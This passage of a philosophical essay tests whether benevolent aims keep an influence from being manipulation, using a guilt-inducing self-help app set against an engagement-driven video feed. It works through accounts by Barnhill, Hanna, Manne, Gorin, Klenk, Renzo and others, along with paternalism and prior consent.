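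If unwarranted guilt typically isn't in people's interest, the guide manipulates the user. Because it was built to help her, she is more likely to benefit from staying than a user of the feed, but this only moves the guide to the bottom left of the table, next to the nurse. The feed is at the bottom right, because another hour of videos will probably do its user no good.

The guide's designer could object that this describes the influence too broadly. He makes people feel guilty only if they have asked for help, and only about leaving an exercise that helps them. Perhaps this narrower kind of guilt typically does serve their interests. Barnhill can hardly reject all narrow descriptions, since she distinguishes controlled from uncontrolled malice and reaches opposite verdicts about them. But if the designer can include his helpful purpose in the description, the nurse can too. Flirtation that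 gets patients to take drugs they need is typically very good for them, so on that description Medicine would no longer be manipulation. To keep her verdict, Barnhill has to classify influences by the psychological state they exploit, not by who exploits it or why. That puts the guilt the guide causes in the same class as other unwarranted guilt.

Barnhill's clause does leave a benevolent designer one odd way to avoid manipulation. He could replace the guilt with petty rivalry, for example by telling the user that she is on course to save more money this month than her sister. Suppose he considers the rivalry unworthy of her but knows that she has it under control, and that this kind of rivalry usually helps people to save. On Barnhill's definition he doesn't manipulate her, because he uses a motive that tends to benefit the person who has it. A bank that sent the same message because it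 wanted her deposits would not be manipulating her either.

### Hanna's objective standard

Hanna's account doesn't require any effect on the person's interests. In a 2015 paper on libertarian paternalism, the policy of steering people towards better choices while leaving their options open, he suggests that at least some types of manipulation involve intentionally using nonrational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse". One of his paradigm cases, which Werner cites, is a person who adopts a certain tone of voice because she knows it will keep her listener from thinking for herself. It doesn't matter whether the listener would have reached a good decision on her own. By this standard the nurse probably manipulates her patient too, since he stops thinking about the drug and responds to her charm.

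The influencer must intend to use the means but need not intend to make anyone's thinking worse. Hanna also holds that an objective standard, not the influencer's opinion, determines what counts as worse. He supports this with the case of a sincere cult leader, which *Manipulation and Influence*, a University of Sheffield thesis, discusses at length. The leader recruits people with common cult tactics, short of coercion, and believes that these tactics help recruits see the truth and make a prudent decision about joining. By his own ideals, the leader is leading nobody astray, but Hanna doesn't think this clears him of manipulation.

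The thesis defends the influencer's standard by arguing that some techniques are manipulative however sincere the person using them is. Its main example is "love bombing", in which cult members overwhelm a newcomer with affection. The affection is exaggerated by definition, so a leader who understands the technique knows he is deceiving people. The argument works well for techniques that involve deception. The thesis also applies it to conditioning, where it is less convincing, because the thesis describes elsewhere how a psychologist might condition an anxious patient to want what the patient already has reason to want. A leader who sees himself as that kind of psychologist deceives nobody about his affection. If he is wrong about what he is doing to people's minds, only something like Hanna's standard explains why he is manipulating them.

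A sincere but mistaken helper is in the same position. Noggle's original definition distinguished between the guide's two imagined designers because only one of them thought the guilt was warranted. On Hanna's view, they do the same thing to the user. If the presence of strangers isn't a reason to stay up, both designers manipulate her by making her give it too much weight. If it is a reason, neither manipulates her, at least not in this way. Outsiders can therefore assess the message without guessing what a designer was thinking.

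The standard is harder to apply when an influence makes someone's deliberation worse in one respect and better in another. The user is tired late at night, so her thinking may already be poor when the message arrives. The guilt makes her overestimate what she owes to strangers, but it may also offset a passing urge to quit that would have made her forget why she signed up. If any worsening is enough, the guide manipulates her, and so does almost everyone who tries to rouse a tired friend with a slightly unfair remark. If only the overall balance matters, a skilful designer could introduce one distortion to cancel another and claim to have improved her thinking. The thesis's own definition is the strict one, so leading someone away from a single ideal is enough, even if she comes closer to another.

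"Worse" also needs a measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers recognise many kinds of reason, including objective and subjective, and moral and prudential. The user may have a prudential reason to go to bed even though her plan was to continue, and guilt that makes her overlook one of these reasons may help her act on the other. Hanna's standard does not depend on the designer's opinion, but someone still has to decide which of the user's reasons count.

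### Meddling that works

On a pure harm test, an influence is manipulation only if it leaves the person worse off. This would give benevolent influencers a simple defence, since anyone who succeeded in helping a person could not have manipulated that person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few if any people defend even the parallel ethical claim that manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms the person. If that claim were true, showing that well-meant nudges help people would settle the debate over whether they are wrongfully manipulative.

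Kate Manne argues against the harm test in *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, using the example of the French film *Amélie*, whose heroine secretly sets out to make people happy. Amélie arranges an unlikely love affair and convinces a widow that her husband, who had left her and then died in an accident, had wanted to come back.

Amélie means well and isn't pursuing her own advantage. Her schemes mostly work, and the results are good, at least on the surface, for the people concerned. Yet Manne finds her behaviour manipulative and thinks these people would have a fair complaint against her if they found out. On this argument, an influence can succeed, benefit its target and still be manipulation.

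Manne also argues that the complaint belongs to the manipulated people themselves. Suppose Frank gives Jane a pair of earrings that he has stolen. He has wronged the owner of the earrings but not Jane, who has merely benefited. If manipulating people for their own good simply broke a general moral rule, the widow would be in Jane's position. Manne thinks she plainly isn't, because Amélie has wronged the widow herself.

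Manne's own explanation partly supports the harm theorist, however. She favours the veto power view of well-being, on which love, knowledge or pleasure is good for a person only if she is willing to have it. Someone who doesn't want a love affair gains nothing from a blissful one that a stranger has engineered. A person can also veto the way a good comes to her. She may be looking for love and still not want her friends to seat her next to a suitable stranger at dinner. If Manne is right, it is doubtful whether Amélie benefits anyone who would have refused her help, and her schemes may do harm after all. Manne herself says such interference is often harmful.

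This weakens the argument, but the harm test still fails. Failing to benefit someone isn't the same as harming her, and Manne allows that an unwanted intervention may leave a person no better and no worse off. She regards manipulativeness as a vice even when it is harmless. Someone who rejects the veto power view can keep the original argument, in which the benefit is real.

A defender of the harm test can best reply that Amélie is a meddler and that "manipulation" is the wrong word for what she does. Manne herself calls her a meddler and a busybody who should mind her own business, and says at the outset that calling such conduct manipulative names the problem without pinpointing it. The defender can agree that Amélie behaves badly, and even wrongs people, while reserving "manipulation" for influence that harms them.

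But meddling and manipulation are different faults, and either can occur without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who keeps offering sound arguments to someone who has every right to make her own decision and has made it clear that she doesn't want to hear them. He is meddling, but he doesn't seem to be manipulating her. The nurse in Medicine is the opposite case. Getting patients to take their drugs is her job, so she isn't meddling, and if her flirting is wrong, the fault must lie in how she influences the patient. The same is true of the guide, because the user asked for its help. Defenders of the harm test would have to say that the nurse's flirting is innocent charm. Barnhill agrees that flirting can be an innocent way to ask someone out, but charm has some bearing on whether to go on a date and none on whether to take a heart drug.

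On Manne's view, the user's request for help does count in the guide's favour. She thinks a surprise party is fine when the host has good grounds for presuming that the guest would welcome it, and she sees nothing wrong with frightening people who have paid to watch a horror film. Amélie had no such grounds, since she hardly knew the people whose lives she rearranged. The guide's designer has grounds for presuming that someone who signs up to curb her shopping wants help with that goal, but not that she is willing for an app to make her feel guilty about strangers. The designer could ask her when she signs up. Her later gratitude is less reliable evidence, because an influence can create the preferences by which a person afterwards judges it.

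### When the verdict arrives

If manipulation is judged by its effects, it may be impossible to tell at the time whether an influencer is manipulating someone. Suppose the guide's message keeps two users up on the same night. One finishes the exercise and gradually gets her shopping under control. The other sleeps badly, makes a serious mistake at work and gives up on the programme. On a pure harm test, the guide manipulated only the second user, although it sent both of them the same sentence for the same reason and nobody could have known that evening which one would be harmed. Noggle adopted the influencer's standpoint partly to avoid this kind of result.

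Barnhill's clause about interests largely avoids the problem, because a designer can estimate in advance what a kind of influence typically does and what it is likely to do in a given context. Her definition still requires the influence to succeed, so the guide hasn't manipulated a user who rolls her eyes and closes the app. Manne distinguishes manipulating someone from behaving manipulatively, which a person can do without success. A designer can therefore know that he is behaving manipulatively by sending a message, even if he can't predict whether it will work on a particular user.

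Hanna's standard doesn't require waiting months to see whether the user's shopping improves, as a harm test or a law that required proof of harm might, because any damage to her deliberation happens within seconds. The difficulty is that the company's records show only that she stayed, not whether she weighed her plan against her tiredness or just couldn't bear to be the first to leave. To find out, the company would have to ask users what they were thinking when they decided to stay, and compare their answers with those of users who had received a plain reminder of their own plan.

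## Accounts based on how the influence works

On a process-based account, it matters in its own right whether a user stays because she feels guilty or because she remembers her own plan. Philosophers disagree about what "how an influence works" includes. If it includes only what happens in the user's mind, a benevolent aim seems to make no difference, since the feed and the guide are stipulated to affect their users in the same way. It could also include the purpose the company lets her see, what the message would have been if her situation had been different, or why someone chose the message, and each of these is another way the guide could differ from the feed.

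### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed an influential account of this kind in 2019. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes them as saying that manipulation is hidden influence, which affects people in ways they aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of.

Framing effects fit this account well. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die. A patient can understand the figure she is given without noticing how the choice of figure affects her decision. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, imagines a Dr Rasmussin who uses this effect on a ninety-year-old woman. She insists on an expensive treatment that he considers futile and has already decided not to give her. Rather than hurt her by saying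 so, he mentions only the 10% who die, and she "refuses" the treatment herself. His motive is kind, but on the hidden-influence account he still manipulates her, because she doesn't know what he is doing.

The user of either app can read the sentence on her screen, and with a moment's thought she could notice the twinge of guilt. She is much less likely to find out that the company tried other sentences and kept this one because it stopped the most people from leaving. If being aware of an influence only means noticing the feeling, neither app manipulates her, but if it also means knowing why the sentence is there, both do. The verdicts match either way because the guide's user sees no more of how the message works than the feed's user does, and it would be just as hidden if the aim were to benefit her.

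Alan Strudler suggested a slightly different condition in 2005. He thinks someone manipulates a person if he changes her behaviour through a chain of events that works only because she is unaware of it. This condition could separate the cases. Suppose each app printed a note under its message, explaining that the app uses this sentence because it keeps people from leaving. The feed's user might be annoyed and close the app, while the guide's user might stay because she wants help to keep going. Then only the feed's influence would depend on the user's ignorance. But this difference would come from what each user wants, and a company could establish it only by printing the note and counting who stayed.

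The standard counterexamples to the view that manipulation must be hidden are nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips. A guilt trip is hard to miss, and a person can know exactly what her mother is doing, feel guilty anyway and cancel her holiday. Jongepier and Klenk add that people often complain that advertisements are obviously manipulative. If manipulation were hidden by definition, these people would be misusing the word.

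Jongepier and Klenk also list some replies. One is that an open guilt trip may really be coercion, but a parent whose teenager nags for a phone has an acceptable alternative, which is to say no and put up with the noise. Another is that the manipulator only has to intend to hide the influence, but the teenager doesn't try to hide anything. The most promising reply for apps distinguishes two ways of knowing. A user may know in a general way that companies design feeds to hold her attention, but lose sight of this when absorbed in one. The same could happen to the guide's user, however, so this reply wouldn't separate the two cases either.

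### Hidden purpose

Some philosophers think that manipulation requires hiding the intention behind the influence, but not the influence itself. *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation* maintains that a manipulator always projects intentions that differ from her real ones. This would explain why manipulation gets past people's judgment. Someone who knows that a friend is trying to influence her, but misunderstands his aim, may see no need to consider resisting.

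This account can classify the feed's message as manipulation without classifying the guide's that way. If the guide told the user when she signed up that it would try to keep her going until she had finished each exercise, she knows what its message is for. The feed's message sounds like a friendly remark about the other people there, and nothing on the screen connects it with the company's income.

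However, the verdicts differ only because one company has disclosed its purpose. If the feed added "We earn more when you stay", it would no longer be manipulating anyone on this account, even though its aim would still be selfish. The guide, for all its kind aim, would be manipulating the user if her worried sister installed it on her phone disguised as a game. A benevolent aim helps only indirectly, because a company has little reason to hide a purpose that its users share and so will often disclose it.

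How much the company has to disclose also matters. It has announced the guide's goal, but not the plan to reach that goal by making the user feel guilty. If hiding the intended method is enough for manipulation, the guide is in the same position as the feed until the company discloses that too.

Gregory Whitfield's 2020 definition, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also requires that a manipulator try to get someone to want or do something other than what he takes her to want or intend. He must do so by methods that obscure his intentions and let him deny them. At midnight the guide's user intends to leave, and the designer knows it, so the guide seems to meet the first part of the definition just as the feed does. But the definition doesn't specify which of her intentions counts, and if the designer goes by the plan she made when she signed up, he isn't working against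 her will.

Nagging is a problem for Belohrad and Whitfield too. The teenager says that he or she wants a phone, and adolescents who press a friend to smoke are open about wanting him to smoke. Whitfield replies that a manipulator only needs to be able to plausibly deny his intentions if challenged. But nagging works, and still looks like manipulation, even when the person doing it couldn't plausibly deny their intentions.

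### Bypassing and subverting reason

On another account, manipulation bypasses a person's reason. Eric Cave developed one version in papers from 2007 and 2014. He distinguishes a person's concerns, which are conscious attitudes in favour of something, from motives she is unaware of. "Motive manipulation" works by engaging the unconscious motives. In an example that Gorin borrows from him, two people are on their way to a play that one grudgingly agreed to see. The reluctant one deliberately triggers the other's unconscious compulsion to check the stove, and they turn back and miss the play. Cave does not claim that all manipulation works like this.

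Whether the guide's message is motive manipulation depends on facts about the user that the example doesn't specify. If she consciously wants not to let the others down, the message appeals to a concern of hers. If it works through a fear she doesn't recognise, of being the first to leave a group, it engages an unconscious motive. The feed's message would engage the same concern or motive in her. Reminding her of her plan to stop shopping would plainly appeal to a concern, but the guide would then be using a different technique.

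Taken literally, the view that manipulation bypasses reasoning covers too few cases. None of the ten tactics that Irving might try on Tonya cuts out her reasoning altogether. In Gorin's Election case, a candidate called Jones needs the votes of religious conservatives, so he quotes Scripture at his rallies, although he is very sceptical about God and the Bible. Jones plausibly manipulates these voters, but his plan depends on their ability to reason, since they have to conclude that he is like them and that this is a reason to vote for him.

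Loosening the definition so that manipulation is any non-rational influence makes it too broad. It would count both the feed and the guide as manipulating their users, but it would also count a graphic warning about smoking or texting at the wheel, which can move people who already know the facts and which few would call manipulative. The same goes for asking someone to imagine how it would feel to be on the receiving end of what she is about to do. Reclassifying some emotional appeals as rational doesn't help, since one must then say which ones, and that is nearly the original question.

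The guide's designer might object, as some defenders of nudges do, that some non-rational influence is unavoidable. A doctor has to state the odds in one form or another, and an app has to show something when a user leaves, even if it's a blank screen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a man on a crowded subway train who can't avoid bumping into people, but who uses the crush to push a rival for a job out of the door. The push isn't excused just because some bumping was inevitable, and having to show something doesn't excuse choosing the sentence that causes guilt.

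Gorin considers the more careful claim that manipulation either bypasses or subverts reason. He tries three readings of "subvert" and finds counterexamples to each.

| How the influencer subverts reason | A case that fits | A case that doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| He creates a state of mind in which the person can't reason properly | Officials frighten the public before proposing a law that tightens their grip on power | Dr Rasmussin only exploits a bias that his patient already has |
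| He keeps her reasoning from serving her own ends, given what she believes and values | Dr Rasmussin's patient turns down a treatment that her own values favour | A doctor frames the odds so that a severely depressed patient makes the choice that fits her considered judgment |
| He keeps her reasoning from leading her to what she really has reason to do | A speaker passes off an argument that he knows to be bad as a good one | Someone who plans to tell a huge lie in two months first earns trust with sound advice |

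The depressed patient's illness makes it difficult for her to act on her own judgment, and the doctor's framing moves her to act when her reasoning can't. Gorin thinks the doctor still manipulates her, despite the benevolent aim. But he doesn't think the manipulation is even pro tanto wrong, because she isn't responsive enough to reasons at the time and the choice is one she has good reason to make. The guide's designer could try to use this defence, since his users are tired and it is late. But ordinary tiredness rarely stops anyone from following a plain reminder, and the company sends the sentence to everyone who is about to leave, however alert they are.

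Gorin's boldest example combines a public-spirited aim with good arguments. Candidate Green wants only to cut greenhouse gases, which most voters don't care about. She learns from pollsters which other policies are popular, argues for them persuasively, wins, and then pushes through environmental measures that most of her supporters oppose. Gorin thinks Green has acted manipulatively even if the popular policies are the right ones. This may be correct, but Green also hides her main aim from the voters. If she had announced at every rally that she had picked her other policies from a poll and would put the climate first, it would be much harder to say that she had manipulated people who voted for her anyway. Belohrad's account therefore explains the example at least as well as Gorin's suggestion that Green uses good reasons merely because they work.

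### Influence that tracks reasons

Gorin's 2018 definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, describes manipulation as a process of influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". An influence tracks a person's reasons if the influencer would change it or give it up when those reasons changed, much as a thermometer's reading would change if the temperature did.

Gorin used the Election case for another purpose, but it also illustrates this idea. Jones quotes Scripture because it wins votes. He would keep quoting the passages for as long as they worked, even if he discovered that they had no bearing on his platform. He would drop them if they stopped working, even if they supported it. A devout candidate might read the same passages to the same crowd and win the same votes, but she would stop if she realised that she had misunderstood them. The two speeches sound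 identical, but the speakers would change them for different reasons.

The feed and the guide could differ in this way too. Suppose people do the guide's exercise together, and the guide shows its sentence only when those still there can't finish without the user, and never after the bedtime she entered when she signed up. On a given night, both apps might show the same words, and both users might feel the same mild guilt. But the guide would not have shown those words if its user had had no reason to stay, while the feed would have shown them regardless.

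By contrast, the original guide shows the sentence because the sentence keeps people there, so, like the feed, it fails to track reasons. A company that cares about its users is more likely to add the conditions about group work and bedtime, but its concern doesn't change the process until it adds them.

A guide could also track users' reasons when deciding whom to keep but not when deciding how to keep them. For example, it might message only users who would benefit from staying, but make them feel guilty about strangers because guilt works best. Gorin would probably still call this manipulation, since he counts the depressed patient's doctor as a manipulator. The doctor also steers her towards something she has reason to choose, using a frame unrelated to those reasons.

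Massimo Renzo's definition, from a 2025 paper that the encyclopedia also quotes, explicitly covers such a guide. Renzo thinks manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons. The victim may fail to do what she has reason to do, or may do it for the wrong reason. A user who finishes the exercise to avoid deserting people who don't need her has done something sensible for the wrong reason, and if the designer intended that, he has manipulated her.

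The word "deliberately" makes Gorin's definition depend again on the influencer's state of mind. The guide's designer in the earlier example sincerely believes that people who start a session together owe one another their company. He may be wrong, but he isn't deliberately ignoring anyone's reasons, so Gorin's definition seems to clear him of manipulation, as Noggle's original one did. According to Werner, Gorin himself has described his account as similar to Noggle's. A company that never asks what reasons its users have is harder to classify, because it is unclear whether someone can deliberately fail to do something they never considered.

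### Levers and recklessness

In her 1995 account of manipulation in politics, Claudia Mills argues that a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, knowing that they are bad. She also argues that a manipulator judges reasons by whether they work, treating them as "causal levers". Gorin points out that these claims conflict, because someone who cares only about what works will use a good reason whenever it works better, and then he isn't disguising anything.

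The two parts also give different results for the guide. If manipulation requires a bad reason in disguise, the guide manipulates the user only if its designer thinks that the other participants give her no good reason to stay. If treating reasons as levers is enough, the guide manipulates her whatever he thinks of the reason, because he kept the sentence for its effect, as the feed's designer did.

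Marcia Baron's 2014 account concerns a similar carelessness. She thinks a manipulator need not intend to lead anyone astray. It is enough that he aims to get the other person to do what he wants and is reckless about how he does it. He need not even be aware of this aim. Baron does think some intention is necessary, and Jongepier and Klenk repeat her example of an apology that sounds very odd: "I am so sorry that I manipulated you. I didn't mean to". It is difficult to imagine manipulating someone by accident, the way one might step on someone's foot.

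A benevolent influencer can easily meet both of Baron's conditions. A designer who wants the user to finish her exercise still wants her to do something, even if it is good for her. Recklessness can be read in its legal sense, since the title of Baron's paper includes *mens rea*, the legal term for the guilty mind that most crimes require. In criminal law, a reckless person typically knows of a risk and takes it anyway, while a negligent person fails to notice a risk he should have noticed. The guide's designer knows that his sentence works through guilt, so he is reckless in this sense if he sends it without caring whether the guilt is warranted. A designer who never asked why the sentence worked might only be negligent, and it is less clear whether Baron's condition covers him.

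### Klenk's negligence account

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Michael Klenk argues that manipulation is negligent influence, in a special sense of "negligent". The manipulator is negligent in that he doesn't choose his method for its ability to reveal reasons to the other person. A method reveals reasons if it makes her more likely to do what her reasons support, and to do it because she recognises them. Klenk compares this with Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech by someone who doesn't care whether what he says is true. A manipulator may happen to use a good argument, just as such a speaker may happen to say something true.

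Klenk also states his view more formally, as two conditions, and someone who fails either of them is manipulating. The first is that if a method had not revealed reasons, the influencer would have chosen another. The second is that any method he chose would have revealed reasons. Klenk adds the second because of a case in which someone can influence Mr Spock, the relentlessly logical officer in *Star Trek*, only by sending him written proofs. Proofs always reveal reasons, so this person meets the first condition however bad his purposes are, but he also meets the second. A sincere teacher whose explanation turns out to be useless fails the second condition, though hardly anyone would call her a manipulator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a simpler wording from a 2022 paper, in which the manipulator disregards whether his method reveals reasons. The teacher is not a manipulator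 under that wording, and it is the better one to apply to the guide.

Klenk thinks an influence can be manipulative even if its aim is benevolent. One of his main examples is a school cafeteria manager who knows that pupils take more of whatever he puts in certain places, and uses this to promote healthy food. The manager isn't trying to give anyone a faulty belief or desire, so Klenk thinks Noggle's original account can't explain why this is manipulation. Klenk's explanation is that the manager chose the arrangement because it gets pupils to eat healthy food, not because it helps them see why they should.

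The guide's company is in the manager's position. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that it tests two messages. The sentence about the others keeps 62% of users, and a plain reminder, "You have two steps left in the plan you made on Sunday", keeps 58%. The company uses the sentence about the others, although the reminder would have told users something relevant to their decision. If the results were reversed, the company would use the reminder, which does reveal a reason, but it would choose it only because it kept more users. On Klenk's view, the guide manipulates its users in both cases, even though in the second they read only an honest and useful reminder.

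This result is surprising, but Klenk already accepts something like it. He counts a politician who gives voters sound environmental arguments merely to win their votes as a manipulator. The company can also avoid the charge fairly easily. Before the test begins, someone can remove every message that doesn't give users a reason bearing on their decision, and the software can then pick the most effective of the rest.

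Klenk also considers asking whether the influencer cares that the *outcome* is reasonable for the other person. This test would suit benevolent influencers such as the guide's company much better, but he rejects it. Someone who puts up a poster setting out the real benefits of a new medicine isn't manipulating the people who walk past, even if he doesn't care about the ends of every one of them. In Klenk's view, a person does seem manipulative if they care about the outcome but not the means, but not if they care only about the means. If so, a devoted guide could be manipulative even when an honest but indifferent video feed is not.

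### Joan's gifts

Kate Manne uses the example of Joan to question how much intention manipulation requires. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who she thinks pay her too little attention. The presents look like a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, but Joan does not consciously intend this. Manne suggests that people can even behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to.

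If Joan is manipulating her relatives, people's honest reports of their own aims can't settle whether they are manipulators, because she might sincerely describe herself as generous. Klenk's account fits her quite well. He thinks that people who sulk, charm or apply pressure are often driven by a need to get what they want, whether or not they know it. They haven't planned anything, but they haven't tried to show anyone a reason either.

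Yet Joan must have an aim, even if she doesn't realise it. Otherwise nothing would distinguish her from a generous aunt whose presents happen to make people uncomfortable. One sign that she wants attention would be that she gave fewer presents once her relatives began to visit. So the example supports dropping the requirement of a conscious plan, but not the requirement of an aim.

By this measure, the designer who tests fifty messages and never thinks about guilt has more than enough intention for manipulation. He consciously wants users to stay, whereas Joan isn't conscious of wanting visits, and he lacks only a plan for how users should feel. Anyone who thinks Joan manipulates her relatives should also think the designer manipulates users, whether he works on the feed or on the guide. A defender of stricter definitions can deny that Joan is manipulative, but that makes it hard to explain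 why people call small children manipulative, since children often can't form the complicated intentions a strict definition requires.

### Ordinary kindness

Klenk's account seems to count a lot of ordinary kindness as manipulation. For example, a man finds his friend in tears, puts an arm round her and tells a silly story until she laughs. He does this because it usually cheers her up, and he would have made her a cup of tea instead if that had worked better. He doesn't consider whether the story will reveal any reasons to her.

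Klenk doesn't discuss this objection under that name, but he could give two replies. One rests on his claim that revealing reasons need not involve arguments, because people can also respond to reasons through their feelings. An arm round the shoulder may help the friend see that she isn't alone, which is true and gives her reason to take comfort. This reply covers some kindness, but probably not the silly story, and it covers nothing the man chose purely because it works.

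His other reply is that such conduct is manipulation but isn't wrong. Klenk says that lovers may legitimately manipulate each other, and that parents often manipulate their young children. Jongepier and Klenk say in passing that comforting a friend is arguably manipulative, but fine. Klenk thinks manipulation is wrong only where the situation calls for persuasion instead.

This reply is consistent, but it makes the verdict on the guide less damaging. If cheering up a friend also counts as manipulation, then calling the guide manipulative isn't yet a criticism. One must also show that a self-help app should use persuasion with its users. Klenk offers some support for this. He thinks manipulation becomes less acceptable the better the other person can reason for herself, which is why parents should explain more to their children as they grow up. The guide's user is an adult who made a plan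 and can understand a reminder of it, so Klenk's allowance for parents of young children hardly applies to her case.

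## Influence meant to free someone from a craving

The guide's sentence about the other participants changes only what its user does tonight, but she signed up for the programme to stop wanting to shop so much. Suppose the exercise shows her pictures of shop windows, each followed by a photograph of the unopened parcels in her hallway, and repeats this every night until she no longer feels drawn to the windows. This is preference shaping, meaning influence that changes what a person wants and not only what she does. The exercise works by conditioning, so it gives her no new reasons.

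There are two reasons to treat such influence as a special case. First, people often describe a craving as something that has hold of them, so removing it seems to give them back control. Second, there is no agreed outside standard for judging desires, whereas a false belief stays false whatever anyone does to the believer's mind. If a desire is good or bad only by a person's own standards, an influence that changes those standards along with the desire leaves no fixed standard to judge it by.

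### Three users of the same exercise

Ines buys clothes most nights and hates doing it. She thinks she has far more reason to pay off her debts, and she has asked the guide to help her stop wanting the clothes. Ruth is ambivalent. On Sundays, when she reads her bank statement, she thinks the shopping is a waste, but by Friday she thinks life is short and the coats are lovely. Gloria collects vintage coats, can just about afford them, and considers them one of the best things in her life. The guide came free with her bank account, and its software has classed her as a compulsive shopper based on her spending. Harry Frankfurt made a similar distinction in a 1971 paper on free will, between an addict who wishes he didn't want the drug and one who is glad he does.

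Cholbi's *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* discusses the view that paternalists do wrong by substituting their own judgment for another person's about what to pursue or how to pursue it. His version of this view divides rational agency into three powers. Roughly, recognition is seeing that something is worth pursuing, discrimination is deciding which of several such things matters most, and satisfaction is finding the means. In these terms, the guide takes over only the choice of means for Ines, and she asked it to. For Ruth, it decides which of two things she cares about should take priority. For Gloria, it replaces her view of what is worth having.

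The verdict on each case also depends on what "ideal desire" means. The table is based on the assumptions that manipulating someone means trying to move her away from the ideal, and that the guide's designer thinks all three women should want to shop less.

| | The ideal is what she thinks she has most reason to want | The ideal is what the designer thinks she should want |
|---|---|---|
| **Ines**, who disowns her craving | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
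| **Ruth**, who is ambivalent | Unclear, because she has no settled view | Not manipulation |
| **Gloria**, who endorses her desire | Manipulation | Not manipulation |

The middle column uses Noggle's ideal for desires. The right-hand column uses the designer's own standard, by which a sincere designer is always improving people and so never counts as manipulating them. A benevolent aim therefore fully protects him from the charge of manipulation only if he may also choose the standard for judging that aim.

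He could defend that choice in Gloria's case only by meeting the conditions that Grill (2012) sets out in *Paternalism*. On a subjectivist theory of the good, something can be good for a person only if she finds it good, so a helper can benefit her only where she fails to get what she herself values, as Ines does. To justify interfering with someone for an end that she rejects, a helper must accept both an objectivist theory of the good and paternalism. Grill also warns against calling behaviour involuntary merely because its results look bad. Anyone who does so imposes his own standards of reasonableness, even if he calls the behaviour a compulsion. The guide's software does much the same when it infers a craving from Gloria's spending.

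The designer may also be wrong about Gloria, who knows what the coats do for her, while the designer may know only what they cost. *Evaluating Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) gives a welfarist objection to manipulation alongside the Kantian one about dignity. The welfarist objection is that manipulation displaces the choices of the people whose lives are at stake.

He can still try to persuade her, for example by showing her what she has spent over five years and letting her think about it. If she then asked for the exercise, she would be in Ines's position. If he starts with the exercise instead, she may come to agree with him only because the coats no longer appeal to her. Ruth, by contrast, needs help making up her mind. The exercise would decide for her by making one option less attractive, and a designer who treats Sunday's Ruth as the real one has already taken a side.

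### Irving, Tonya and the end that Irving imposes

Tonya, whom Irving keeps from going back to her abusive partner, is closest to Ines, because she is tempted to act against her own decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doesn't specify Irving's tactic, but whether he manipulates her depends on it. Suppose he reminds her vividly of the night she left. The fear she feels fits the facts and bears on her decision, so on most accounts he isn't manipulating her. Suppose instead that, with the same aim, he tells her that the friends who helped her move out will despise her if she returns, although he knows they won't. He then brings her desires into line with her own judgment by giving her a false belief and making her feel shame based on it.

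The case is a problem for the view that manipulation is wrong when and because it undermines autonomy, since Irving seems to be supporting a decision that Tonya made autonomously. A defender of that view could accept that Irving does nothing even slightly wrong. Or she could argue that he briefly undermines Tonya's autonomy but strengthens it overall, which would explain why his conduct is pro tanto wrong but acceptable on balance. This second answer won't satisfy people who think it is wrong to undermine a person's autonomy even in order to increase it.

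In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen denies that manipulation as such is even pro tanto wrong. He argues that none of the features that could make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. Even if he is right, this doesn't show that Irving did nothing wrong in the version with the friends, because a particular act of manipulation can still be wrong if it involves a lie.

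Massimo Renzo's objection to Irving applies whether or not Irving lies. Renzo thinks that a manipulator leaves a person's capacity to reason in place and exploits it to carry out his plan. This uses her as a means, which Kant's ethics forbids. Renzo thinks the objection holds even when the plan is for her to get what she wants, and the manipulator seems to serve her end rather than his own. As the encyclopedia quotes him, "I am still imposing my end on you." The manipulator's end is now that she should reach her goal. He has made her happiness his concern, but he doesn't treat her as free to choose whether and how to pursue that goal.

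If Tonya has changed her mind about leaving, perhaps because her partner has spent a year in treatment and she judges that he is no longer dangerous, Irving is overruling her about whether to pursue the goal of staying away. He may have excellent reasons, but he can't claim to be serving her decision. If she still thinks she should stay away and only feels a pull to go back, she has already decided to pursue that goal. Irving has then taken from her only the choice of how to pursue it, which she could have given him herself.

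### Consent given in advance

Suppose Tonya had told Irving a month earlier, "If I start talking about going back, make me feel terrible about it. Exaggerate if you have to." Irving would then be like Odysseus's sailors. Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens without dying, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore whatever he said once the singing began. Grill reports that philosophers either don't count the sailors' refusal to untie him as paternalism or treat it as a special case, which some call self-paternalism.

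*Internal and External Paternalism* proposes a definition that gives a different result. Under it, interfering with a person for her good is paternalistic if it is against her will, without her consent, or contrary to her values or desires, and any one of these is enough. Odysseus consented, but he was also struggling against the ropes, so the sailors seem to have acted against his will at that moment. The paper also counts paternalistic manipulation as a form of interference, so Irving would be acting paternalistically if Tonya now wants to go back, whatever she asked of him last month.

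Does her earlier request also stop his influence from being manipulation? Consent can change what kind of act something is, or it can just make the act acceptable. David Enoch, writing about what consent makes permissible, quotes a remark that it can turn a trespass into a dinner party, since an invited guest isn't trespassing at all. But when Odysseus consents to being tied up, the ropes still restrain him, and his consent only makes it acceptable to use them.

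Which comparison fits depends on the account of manipulation. If manipulation requires a hidden method, a user who fully understood the method and agreed to it is like the host of the dinner party. On Renzo's account, too, she can say that her agency has not been turned against itself, since she is using the guide as she might use an alarm clock. On Noggle's original account, a designer who induces unwarranted guilt is still manipulating her, though with her permission, because requesting the guilt in advance does not make it any more fitting.

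For either purpose, consent must cover the goal, the method and the right to stop. The goal has to be specific enough to limit what the guide may change. Ines agreed to lose her nightly urge to buy clothes, but not to stop enjoying clothes or to feel ashamed of spending money on herself, although either change would lower her bills.

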